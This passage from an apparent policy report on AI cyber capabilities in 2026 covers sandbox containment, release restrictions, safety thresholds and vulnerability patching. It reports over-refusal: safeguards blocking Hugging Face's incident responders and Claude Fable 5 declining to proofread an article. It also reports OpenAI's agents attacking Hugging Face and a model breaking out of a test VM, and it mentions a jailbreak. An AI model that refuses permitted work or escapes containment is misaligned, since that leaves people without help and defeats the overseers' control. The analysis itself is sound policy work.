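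Anthropic has tried to avoid some of this by giving people a model's results without access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Security customers can have Mythos scan their code and suggest patches, but can't instruct it to write an exploit. This is a sensible way to reduce misuse, but the operator still needs a strong sandbox because it is running Mythos on code in which an attacker may have hidden instructions.

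Access programmes can increase the number of sandboxes that have to be strong. Each organisation that gets a model with fewer safeguards is another place where the model can use more of its hacking skill. A Trail of Bits researcher got such a model and found that his usual kind of VM would not contain it.

### Government limits on release

The US government also began to restrict releases in June 2026. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The reason was a jailbreak, a way to get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. Both models returned on July 1, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security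 Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a new one.

An executive order that month also called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

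These interventions concern what the public can use. They did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, most of which came from an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing internally. In *Control Failure*, Dillingham argues that any rule requiring approval before public release has this weakness, because the most capable and least restricted models exist inside the companies first. He wants outside experts to monitor the companies' internal work continuously. Under a draft bill in the House of Representatives, licensed auditors would visit twice a year, which he considers far too seldom when capabilities can jump every couple of months.

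### How companies decide when to add safeguards

Most leading developers have published frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. Each framework sets a capability threshold, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack unaided, and the developer tests each model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or restricts access.

The thresholds vary. The table summarises some of those that the Forum lists as of January 2026.

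| Company | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | Automatically take over a well-protected corporate network, or find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can fix them |
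| Microsoft ("High") | Give someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| OpenAI ("High") | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |

The Forum sees two ideas behind most of these thresholds. One is that a model could let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is that it could carry out whole attacks without human help. Companies could have used simpler thresholds, such as the computing power used to train a model, which the Forum says is easier to measure but a poorer guide to risk. Capability thresholds are imprecise, though, because companies have to judge what counts as "significant" help, and no single test can show whether a model has reached a threshold.

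None of the thresholds in the table mentions breaking out of a sandbox. A model might need only one flaw to escape, while an attack on a company usually takes many steps, so a model could become able to escape before it reached a threshold. OpenAI did tighten its sandboxes when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest cyber threshold, but the thresholds were designed mainly around harm to outsiders.

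The frameworks also depend on containment, so they can't replace it. The Forum says developers often test a model's cyber capability before adding any safeguards, again afterwards, and again close to release. The first test measures the model's greatest capability and shows whether it needs strong safeguards. During that test, only the sandbox and any monitoring around it protect other systems from the model.

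### What the sandbox still has to hold

Safeguards and access restrictions limit what users can do with a model, but they don't reduce its skill in the sandbox when testers switch the safeguards off to measure its full ability. The summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all took place under these conditions. Anthropic states that its models were intentionally running without cyber safeguards in the three incidents it reported in July and in AISI's tests.

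| Measure | Effect on what the public can do with the model | Effect on the skill a test sandbox faces |
|---|---|---|
| Removing offensive skill | Lowers it | Lowers it, but only after the removal |
| Safeguards | Lower it, unless a user gets around them | None while they are off |
| Access restriction | Lowers it for everyone without access | None |

A developer could therefore make a model much safer for the public without making it any easier to contain during testing. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are an extreme example. Safeguards allow Anthropic to offer Fable to everyone, but a sandbox for testing the underlying model has to withstand Mythos.

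### When safeguards block defenders

Safeguards can also hinder people responding to an attack. After the intrusion in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attackers' activity with leading commercial models. This required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own systems. The staff didn't know at the time that the attackers were OpenAI's agents, which had no such restrictions.

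Willison argues that the restrictions may be making everyone less safe. He adds that Claude Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the incident and passed the task to a weaker model. Hugging Face did find a model that worked, so in this case the safeguards delayed the response but did not prevent it. But a delay can be harmful during an attack, and a smaller organisation might not have been able to run its own model.

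Better access programmes could prevent some of these problems. A company can apply for reduced safeguards before an emergency, and Anthropic is working with partners to put Mythos into products for responding to incidents. This helps organisations that plan ahead, but it does less for a company that discovers during an attack that it needs access, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face.

### The argument that control is futile

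Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, goes further and argues that attempts at control are futile, including limits on who may use a model, export controls, blocked queries, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research. Most such measures apply in one country and don't affect models that people run on their own machines. He thinks American companies lead by a few months at most, and that a cheaper open model can match theirs if it has better software around it. As evidence, he cites the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller model to reproduce Mythos' results at finding vulnerabilities.

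Schneier also argues that developers can't make models better at defence without making them better at attack. If the restrictions hinder defenders without stopping attackers, they give attackers an advantage. He would prefer global regulation but considers it almost impossible, so he wants defenders to have the best models and the US government to make clear that it won't ban models with advanced cyber skills.

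His point about open-weight models is hard to dispute. AISI found that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. But the evidence that other models are already equally dangerous is weaker. Aisle's result was about finding flaws, and exploiting them can be much harder. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.1 solved 4 tasks, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. Better software might have narrowed that gap but probably wouldn't have closed it.

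A temporary restriction may still be useful. Anthropic expected in June that models with Mythos-level skill could become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. Schneier and Anthropic therefore largely agree that the lead will be short, but they disagree about whether defenders can do enough in that time.

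Schneier's argument is a reason to build stronger sandboxes to contain models. Restrictions by American companies do not protect an engineer who runs an unrestricted open-weight model. But unlike a government trying to control models worldwide, that engineer controls the machine the model runs on and can sandbox the model there.

### Whether restriction buys enough time

Anthropic says that Glasswing gave defenders time to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. This time helps only if defenders fix flaws much faster than attackers can find them for themselves.

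Anthropic and its partners have found flaws quickly, including more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first month or so. By October, participants had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Fixing them has been slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that presumably counts only flaws already patched and so leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

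By November 2, seven months after Glasswing began, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because it includes minor flaws and doesn't show how long maintainers had had each report.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings since then. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Therefore, 629 is the better measure of fixed flaws. He also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither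 number includes the fixes Glasswing's partners make in their own software.

Those partners seem to have used the time better. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws it found with Mythos Preview, and the security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic says business customers are patching faster because they are fixing their own code and don't have to report flaws to volunteers and wait.

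Maintainers probably have fewer urgent vulnerabilities to fix than the number of findings suggests. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because they did not describe vulnerabilities, and rated another six as low in severity. VulnCheck has also found evidence that attackers exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it attributes to Anthropic. Most may be of little use to attackers, or the fixes may have arrived in time.

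Other people are also finding the same flaws. Findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. When defenders find the same flaws, fixes can come sooner, but VulnCheck had already warned that attackers might find and exploit some before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait before the company publishes a flaw's details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the change to the greater chance of rediscovery and says the 30-day deadline starts in 2027.

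Restriction has therefore given useful time to companies that can fix and update their own software quickly, and less to everyone who depends on volunteers. Sandboxes often depend on volunteers because they tend to use the Linux kernel and other open-source software. Even a published fix may take a long time to reach them, as it did in Trail of Bits' test.
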